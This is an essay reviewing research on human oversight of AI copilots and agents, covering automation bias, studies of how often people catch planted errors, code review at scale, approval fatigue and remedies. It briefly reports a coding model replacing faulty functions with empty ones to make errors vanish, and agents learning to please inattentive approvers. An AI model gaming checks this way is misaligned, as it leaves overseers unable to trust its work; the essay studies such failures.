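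He therefore wants regulators to presume that human oversight will be ineffective "unless proven otherwise". Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task. It would also need experiments, ideally with laypeople first and then with practitioners, showing that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the results. On the ward, this would mean that the copilot could not draft real notes until nurses had been tested on whether they catch wrong doses.

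Sterz and colleagues think it is too early to give up on human oversight, because the evidence is mixed and people do sometimes catch a system's errors. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Many of the failures he cites also involve predictions that the reviewer cannot check at the time. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will offend in two years' time, but the nurse can check a dose against the chart in a minute. Green's objection is therefore weaker for copilots whose output people can check, if they have time to do so.

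Gaube and colleagues reply in effect that a single reviewer should not have to do all the oversight. Their framework includes a template in which an organisation records who watches for which problems, what information they get, and what they may do about it. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared the oversight and each might leave it to the other. The template is useful, but completing it only shows that a hospital has thought about oversight. Gaube and colleagues concede quite a lot to Green by admitting that oversight can become symbolic and that real-time monitoring may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents.

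### Proving that a review works

Green's burden of proof is only fair if organisations can meet it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why this is difficult. The easy method is a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseers that they tend to trust AI too much, and whether there is a stop button. The nurse's hospital could have ticked both items on the day he signed the note.

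The alternative is to watch people at work and count how many bad outputs they catch and correctly override. This directly tests whether review works, but it takes money and research skills, and a result from one ward may not hold on another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test when the software and staff keep changing. Some aims have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always argue afterwards that it was the best one possible. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by starting with a checklist and running an experiment where the answers are unclear.

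A hospital can test how well its nurses catch wrong doses. Suppose it hides 40 wrong doses among several hundred practice notes and the nurses catch 30. The estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%, which is imprecise but rules out both a worthless review and a nearly perfect one. The hospital should also count the correct doses that nurses changed, and remember that people may read more carefully than usual when they know they are being tested. No answer key exists for the fairness of a hiring copilot, so Green's burden of proof would be much harder to meet. It still seems right to place that burden on the organisation that wants to use the tool, because it can choose to wait and applicants have no say in how it screens them.

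A manager, an inspector or a patient's lawyer can learn a lot about a review without running an experiment, by asking:

- What can the reviewer check the suggestion against, and do the logs show that anyone opened it?
- How long would it take to read the suggestion properly, and how long do reviewers spend?
- What happens after someone clicks "reject", and has the suggestion already taken effect by then?
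- Who last overruled the copilot, and what did it cost them?
- Which mistakes does this copilot tend to make, and can the reviewer name one?
- When did anyone last test the reviewers with known errors, and how many did they catch?
- What result would make the organisation stop using the copilot?

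## How often people catch a copilot's errors

Researchers have planted errors in the suggestions that doctors, programmers, writers and students receive, and counted how many errors people caught. They catch from about one in five to well over half, depending mainly on the task, what they already know, and whether anything alerts them to a problem. Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a good copilot makes, which affects how well their results apply to a hospital or a law firm.

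### Trust and automation bias

Following a copilot without checking it is sometimes reasonable. If a copilot is right 99 times in 100 and a nurse working alone would be right 95 times, the nurse does better to follow it when he has no other information. Automation bias begins when he has other information but it doesn't affect what he does. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the concept of automation bias to aviation research.

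A hypothetical example shows how much a sign of error should matter. Suppose 5% of a copilot's drafts give the wrong dose. The medication chart disagrees with the draft in 90% of those cases, and also in 2% of the cases where the draft is right, because somebody forgot to update the chart. Once the nurse sees a disagreement, the chance that the draft is wrong rises from 5% to about 70%. With a better copilot that gets only 1% of doses wrong, it rises to about 31%, which is still high enough to justify calling a pharmacist. The nurse can reasonably trust the better copilot more before he looks at the chart, but ignoring a disagreement would be unreasonable with either copilot. The chart is available evidence even if he never opens it, and whether he should open it depends on how long that takes and how bad a wrong dose would be.

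*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an unusually clear case of automation bias. People classified images of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. People without the AI misclassified that type only 4% of the time, so the right answer was easy to see. With the AI's advice, the error rate was 35%, and it was 32% among people the researchers had warned about AI errors.

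People can also trust a copilot too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to tell lies from true statements with advice from a model. They got 76% right, but would have got about 89% right if they had always followed the advice. An employer who tells staff to be more suspicious of every suggestion may therefore lead them to reject good ones as well as bad ones.

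### Fluency, anchoring and time pressure

A language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Human experts tend to hesitate or qualify what they say when unsure, but AI "carries few markers of doubt", says Wharton School researcher Steven Shaw in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluency increases automation bias but finds no study that tested this directly.

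Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 study in Nature Medicine in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for bad advice. Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks experts test an explanation against what they already know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence.

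Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later judgement. In the same study, people, including doctors, deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Users of copilots that write drafts nearly always see the AI's answer first. An anchor can also draw attention to the wrong places. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written code reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

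People have less opportunity to look for conflicting evidence when they are short of time, and they may leave an error in place if correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI more favourably.

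### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured the effects of time, money and feedback in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Each person answered seven puzzles designed to prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

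Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o or ignore it. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. They were looking for "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to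 receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's harm. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of by themselves, so some people who "followed" it would have given the same answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it understates the effect on people who opened the chat, because it includes puzzles that people answered without opening it.

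The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants a 30-second limit per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but those under the limit who resisted a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one. In the pooled analysis, people under the limit rejected the chatbot's error and solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time. The chatbot could also help them. Those who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

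The third experiment, with 450 people, had the most encouraging result. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and also followed its right answers slightly more often. General suspicion would have led them to reject more right answers too, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. This matters in jobs such as nursing, where people may well have a stronger motive than 20 cents to catch a wrong dose but rarely learn of the mistake within seconds.

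News reports of this research give different figures for how often people followed the AI's wrong answers. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports about 80%, the result of the first experiment. Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article, *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, gives 73.2%, the figure for all three experiments together, including the group with pay and feedback, who followed only 57.9%. In 19.7% of the pooled cases, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle, and in the remaining 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

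Both figures count only the puzzles where people had opened the chat. In the first experiment, people opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which the chatbot's answer was wrong, so they adopted about 42% of all its wrong answers. The higher figures are probably more relevant to a copilot that displays its suggestions without being asked.

People were more likely to follow AI's errors if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did well on a short intelligence test. Shaw and Nave don't think surrendering to AI's judgment is always irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

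### Doctors and planted errors

Doctors can check an AI's suggestion against years of training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether this protects doctors from AI errors when they have also had 20 hours of instruction in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

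Three assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had received which advice. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given sound advice named the correct diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice.

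These averages understate the harm, because half of the second group's cases came with good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the second group scored about 62% on the cases with flawed advice and named the right diagnosis in about 62% of them. The errors did a lot of harm, but the doctors still got most of the cases with flawed advice right, perhaps partly because some never looked at the advice.

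The trial had 22 doctors in each group, so a few unusually careful or careless ones could noticeably change the result. It is good evidence that bad advice lowers performance, but weaker evidence of how much. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect them, but cannot show whether the training helped.

Planting errors lets researchers know exactly which advice is wrong and compare how doctors handle the same case with and without it. But planted errors can't show how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes by itself, or whether its own mistakes are easier to spot than planted ones.

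Experienced specialists can do much worse than the doctors in the skin study. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The initial correct suggestions may explain part of the drop, and a nurse who has signed a hundred good drafts in a row is in a similar situation.

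*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors in real clinics who worked with and without a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and the two groups of doctors didn't differ significantly in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is some reassuring evidence against wholesale copying, but it is little help in estimating how many errors the doctors would catch, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors mostly agreed.

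### Writers who knew how the system worked

Training might work better if it explained how the system works. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter for a customer service job with an AI assistant that offered up to five continuations whenever they pressed a key. The researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half of the participants had watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others had watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generates and filters suggestions.

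People who watched the longer explanation found the assistant easier to use, accepted more faulty suggestions per word, and wrote letters with more errors, although the researchers had expected the explanation to make them more careful. All the participants noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes, and some described deleting them or choosing other suggestions, but they did not catch every mistake, and some ended up in the letters.

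The result is fairly fragile. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the other measure, the share of accepted suggestions that contained an error, fell just short of statistical significance. Two-thirds of the people who watched the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the others, though the researchers found no sign that this explained the difference. The results of a pilot with eight people were in the opposite direction. Still, the study gives employers reason to doubt that explaining how a language model works will make staff better reviewers. A list of the model's common mistakes might be more useful, but the experiment did not test one.

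### Programmers and faults that pass the tests

Programmers can test a copilot's suggestion by running it, which isn't possible with a cover letter or a diagnosis. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on the errors that such testing misses. Participants used a coding agent to write short Python functions. Some of the agent's code was correct, and some had a blatant defect that made the supplied checks fail. The rest had a silent defect, meaning the code passed every check but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on inputs of their own, and question the agent.

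*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment. The 36 participants felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. For example, someone who tests a payroll function only on an ordinary 40-hour week won't find out whether it handles overtime correctly.

Security faults often give no visible sign. In the 14 coding sessions in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One saw that the AI's code took a user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further concerns, and it named a type of attack the participant had not considered. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied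 with flawed code.

Programmers also miss security flaws when they work without a copilot. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) compared programmers with and without GitHub Copilot on two security tasks. Nobody in either group wrote a fully secure program, but most people in both groups were confident that they had. Copilot had no significant effect on how they judged their own work.

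Surveys suggest that many programmers don't check AI-generated code closely. Of the 116 developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and 26.7% used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. Almost all (99.1%) had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, though a single bug among thousands of accepted suggestions would be enough to count.

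An agent's work is even harder to check, because the error may be in any of many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people examined what an agent had done. When given a long record of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

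Beginners did surprisingly well at fixing faults when they were told the code was wrong. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course in Auckland. Whenever a student's prompt produced correct code, the software tried to replace it with a version that contained a subtle bug. About 90% of the 2,636 sessions still ended in success. The course had warned students to expect mistakes, and failing tests showed them when the code was wrong, so the success rate measures how well they repaired known faults. Compared with the results for silent defects, it suggests that finding a fault is often harder than fixing it.

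### Do better models make acceptance safer?

Nobody would keep using a copilot that got half its answers wrong. The puzzles also used GPT-4o, and the cover letters used GPT-3.5, an even older model. These findings may therefore not apply to someone working with a much better model in late 2026.

The age of the models matters less than it might seem, because the researchers planted the errors, and a newer model cannot by itself make a planted error rarer or easier to see. The Qazi group's follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of six cases, this time to test a behavioral nudge.

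The more serious concern is that a better model's own errors may differ from planted ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, with no errors planted. AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but produced no significant gain where it was wrong. People who saw the model's answers adopted the incorrect ones more than half the time.

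Smaller errors are also harder to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. If better models mostly eliminate the large errors, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the rest. Some of those small-looking errors will still be dangerous, such as 10 mg instead of 5 mg.

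People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it among people who label data. In one of its studies, labelers missed more than half of the targets they were looking for when 10% of the items contained one. Combining several labelers' judgements made this worse, because most of them were making the same mistake.

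*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* provides the most direct evidence on AI advice. The researchers varied the accuracy of a simulated system that drew boxes around target letters in images. As its accuracy rose, people became faster and got more answers right overall, but they also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. Experiments with many errors may therefore overestimate how often people would catch an error in everyday use. This assumes that people notice how accurate the system is, but Shaw and Nave's participants seem to have barely noticed until someone told them their results.

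Careful checking also becomes harder to reward as copilots make fewer errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) extends a theoretical result by Bastani and Cachon. Suppose checking an output takes a worker $1 worth of effort and catches half of the errors. If the copilot is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct result by five percentage points, so a bonus of $20 per correct result is just enough to make checking worthwhile. If the copilot is wrong 0.1% of the time, the bonus has to be $2,000. As the error rate falls, an employer who pays only for accurate results will eventually find it cheaper to let people stop checking.

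A better copilot can leave fewer errors in the finished work even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If a reviewer who used to catch half of the errors stops catching any, the share missed doubles from half to all. A copilot that makes fewer than half as many errors would still leave fewer of them, ignoring any correct outputs that reviewers make wrong.

Acceptance can become more dangerous if the improvement is small, or if people respond by using the copilot for more work or riskier work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

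Better models can make the work safer while making reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain. The evidence for this effect on reviewers comes mainly from people who search images or label data. None of the experiments with doctors, writers or programmers described here compared common errors with rare ones. A hospital that replaces its copilot with a better one should test again how often its nurses catch errors, because the old rate may no longer hold.

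### The studies compared

The last column gives each study's closest measure to a catch rate. Some studies counted wrong suggestions that people rejected, while others counted correct final answers, which people could also reach without looking at the suggestion.

| Study | Task | People | Error rate | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Logic puzzles | 1,372 | About half | 20% rejected and solved; 37% with pay and feedback |
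| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnosing written cases | 44 doctors, half of whom received errors | 3 in 6 | About 62%, estimated from the averages |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Rating mammograms | 27 radiologists | 12 in 40, after 10 correct suggestions | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
| Nature Medicine study, in Columbia DBMI | Diagnosing skin conditions | Nearly 800 | Mix of right and wrong advice | Doctors' accuracy held steady; laypeople's fell by about 21% |
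| *EduPanel* | Checking ratings of teaching videos | Experts | Planted errors among correct ratings | 44%, with 10% false alarms |
| Rismani and colleagues | Writing a cover letter | 48 | 2 in 5 | Everyone noticed errors, but some remained in the letters |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Checking an agent's Python code | 36 | Defects in two of three conditions | Participants missed silent defects while feeling confident |
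| *From Preventive to Reactive* | Working with AI-written code | 14 | The AI's own security flaws | 2 of 14 people caught unstated flaws |
| Pădurean and colleagues | Repairing AI-written code | 917 students | Nearly every suggestion | About 90% of sessions succeeded, with warnings and failing tests |

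## Reviewing suggestions that arrive faster than people can read

Most people in these experiments had time to read each suggestion at least once, but someone supervising dozens of agents does not. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had an Anthropic model translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day, with one engineer in charge.

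Nobody can read that much code in a day. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a 2006 study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, which concluded that reviewers should read no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The translation of Bun added just over a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one day's share would take about 229 hours to read, or four hours each for 57 people. An estimate based on the size of the old program gives about 122 hours, which is too low.

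The reading rate is a rule of thumb. Cisco's reviewers found fewer defects per line when they went faster, but they chose their own speed and may have read faster when the code had fewer defects. The company whose review software Cisco was using also did the analysis. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) allowed for differences in developers' ability and recommended 200 lines an hour or less, which would double the review hours. Reviews at that pace found more than half of the defects but still missed many.

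### What replaced reading at Bun

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model, Claude, how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each change and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to look for ways it was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

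Bun also had about 60,000 tests, which make more than a million checks. They are written in a third language, so they worked on both the old program and the new one. Sumner merged the translation only after it had passed the tests on all six types of computer that Bun supports, and he checked that the tests were really running. When the model kept making the same kind of mistake, such as replacing faulty functions with empty ones to get rid of errors, he changed its instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He also read a lot of the new code side by side with the old.

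The translation broke 19 things known to have worked before, and the team has since fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a strong incentive to present the project well. Still, he describes several of the failures in enough detail for other programmers to check them.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code could be good enough for a million lines of new code. He calls the new code "unreviewed", which isn't quite fair, but his question is a good one, as one of the 19 failures shows. Zig runs the code inside an assertion, a built-in check, in every version of a program. The Rust command that replaced it runs that code only in the version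 developers use for debugging, so the released program skipped a step that one feature needed. The two lines looked almost the same, and a person comparing them could easily have missed the difference too.

Tests like Bun's can show that a new program behaves like the old one in the cases they cover. This makes them very useful for a translation but much less useful for a new feature, which has no earlier version to match.

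### How developers keep up

Few teams produce a million lines of code in 11 days, but many still produce code faster than they can review it. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of changes that others can review before adding it to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its staff to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes written with AI also took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to the main program.

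*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a software vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, which were 154% larger on average, and review took 91% longer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects, where the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Among the most prolific submitters, the share of pull requests that another person had formally reviewed fell below 30%. Low-quality submissions also add to reviewers' work. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, though most of them considered it minor.

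For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. Each interview lasted about an hour, and all took place in July and August 2025.

Much of the supervision happened before the agent wrote anything. Developers set limits, for instance by listing things the agent must never delete or keeping a file of standing instructions. They also planned the work with the agent, breaking it into small pieces and sometimes writing the hardest few lines themselves. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision and then forget it hours later.

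Most developers never followed an agent's reasoning as it worked, perhaps because the tasks were small and finished quickly. They reviewed the code afterwards instead. This was hard because they hadn't written the code and so understood it less well, and because they had to check everything again after each fix in case the agent had changed other parts.

The developers coped by taking shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. Others took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. Several trusted the agent most in areas they knew little about. One released a feature in Go, which he had not known a month earlier, and said he had "reviewed every line and they looked legit".

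Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these habits as necessary adaptations, and people probably couldn't manage without some of them. But some are riskier than others. A knowledgeable person who skims may still notice something strange, whereas the developer who didn't know Go had little to check the code against. Not everyone took shortcuts, and one developer who worked on a large shared system said, "I read every single line." We can't tell from the interviews how many errors each shortcut lets through.

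### Approval fatigue and lost skills

People who are asked to approve each step of an agent's work can stop paying close attention to what they approve, even though this seems safer than letting them skim the result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting inattention approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. As with the triage nurses, a high acceptance rate alone proves little, and most of the commands were probably safe.

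A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. The software site Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default on most of its plans. The company benefits when customers leave its agents running for longer, so it has an interest in this result. A classifier can also catch more dangerous commands by blocking many safe ones, so a buyer should ask how often it does. Even so, the testers' review was a weak safeguard by the end of a session.

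Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise agents become worse at it because of the supervision itself. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Catching an agent's errors takes attention, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing.
2. People keep these abilities by using them.
3. An agent that does most of the work leaves its supervisor few chances to use them.
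4. The supervisor therefore becomes less able to catch errors, including the rare and difficult ones that matter most.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could affect the software too. If a developer trains its agents on users' approvals and treats approval as a sign of good work, a tired user who approves a smooth summary without reading it could teach the agent to write more smooth summaries.

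The evidence for fatigue within a session is stronger than the evidence for lasting skill loss, which includes people's own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that an experienced programmer or nurse will catch fewer errors next year. The third premise also depends on how people work. A nurse who writes one discharge note a week without the copilot still practises reading the chart. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of unaided practice, along with breaks and rotation between tasks. The practice takes only some of the time the copilot saves.

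Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that authorising an agent's actions is different from judging the pages a search engine returns, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason not to wait for adaptation, although it doesn't show that adaptation will fail.

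*Human Oversight of AI Copilots* partly agrees with the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Its most convincing reply is that a tired reader still has to read the explanation, and that no screen design can shorten a shift.

The last view is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. Critics reply that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training on human ratings cannot achieve it if the raters have stopped paying attention. They are right about the general claim, but for narrow decisions, Anthropic's classifier suggests that software can already do much better than a person who clicks "approve" all day. Someone must still be accountable for what the software lets through, but that person could review the process instead of every command, as with the clinic's appointment reminders.

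### Smaller batches

The simplest remedy is to give reviewers less to read at once. In a study at Cisco, reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a review covered more than 200 lines, and the study set 400 as the absolute maximum. The purpose of a small change is also easier to see, which is partly why the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed split up tasks.

But smaller batches don't reduce the total amount of code to review. Each day of the Bun project would have produced about 230 batches of 400 lines. Some errors appear only when the pieces are combined, such as when two functions each work alone but store dates differently. If the pieces are tiny, the reviewer is back to approving one command after another. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together, which seems reasonable if the unit takes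 less than an hour to read.

Cisco's programmers also found it helpful to annotate their own changes before a review. Reviewers then found very few defects. After examining 300 of these reviews, the analysts concluded that the programmers had caught their own mistakes while explaining the code, not that the notes had made reviewers less careful. An agent can write such notes instantly, but it is less clear that writing them helps it find its mistakes, so a team should test this before assuming that Cisco's result applies to agents.

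### Whose opinion comes first

Reviewers who form a view before seeing a suggestion can compare the two, which should reduce anchoring and also leaves a record of what they thought. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of opinions in diagnosis with the 70 clinicians whose results Bjerre cites. They had an hour for up to six written cases. The trial randomly assigned them either to see the AI's opinion first or to give their own first and then revise it. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare the two opinions and criticise both.

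| | Average score | Clinicians | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians before seeing the AI's opinion | 75% | 43 | 146 |
| AI's opinion second | 82% | the same 43 | 146 |
| AI's opinion first | 85% | 27 | 108 |
| AI alone | 87% | none | 30 |

Clinicians who used the AI in either order did better than those working with ordinary reference sources. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to detect a difference that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). They were also about a minute faster per case, though this difference was not statistically significant.

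These results weaken the case for forming one's own view first, but they don't settle whether doing so protects people from a bad suggestion, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group of clinicians. When advice is that good, being anchored to it mostly helps. The 75% baseline is also the first attempt by the same people who then revised their answers, so some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look.

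When the AI's opinion came second, it raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. The AI also seemed to be influenced by the clinicians, even though it was instructed to ignore their diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of cases when it had access to them beforehand, compared with 3% when it did not. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore have the software produce its answer without access to the doctor's, and then show the two together.

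People can also cling to their first idea. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians tended to stick to the diagnoses they had made before a model called AMIE suggested others. Forming a view first also takes time the reviewer lacks. Writing a whole discharge note to check a draft of one would take too long, but the nurse could work out the dose from the chart before he looks at the one in the draft. That takes a minute and covers the part most likely to hurt the patient.

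### Confidence cues and deliberate friction

A copilot could also show people where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial with 72 doctors and planted errors in three of six cases, tested this by giving a randomly chosen group a two-part nudge. The first part was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark. The second was a rating for each case, averaged from three language models of different families and shown as a number and a red, amber or green light.

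Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, *p* = 0.016). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points, which is substantial. But the interval is wide, and the trial can't separate the effect of the general cue from that of the lights.

The method depends on the lights being accurate. If all three models make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong answer and has even less reason to check it. A hospital could measure how often this happens by running the ratings on old cases with known answers. It should repeat this test when the copilot changes, since a better model's remaining errors may be the ones that other models also miss.

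The form of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists gained more from a model's step-by-step reasoning than from its list of possible diagnoses, apparently because the reasoning helped them judge whether its answer was correct. That is encouraging for experts who can follow the steps, but such reasoning would be much less helpful to the developer who doesn't know Go. The stated steps also may not be the ones that produced the answer.

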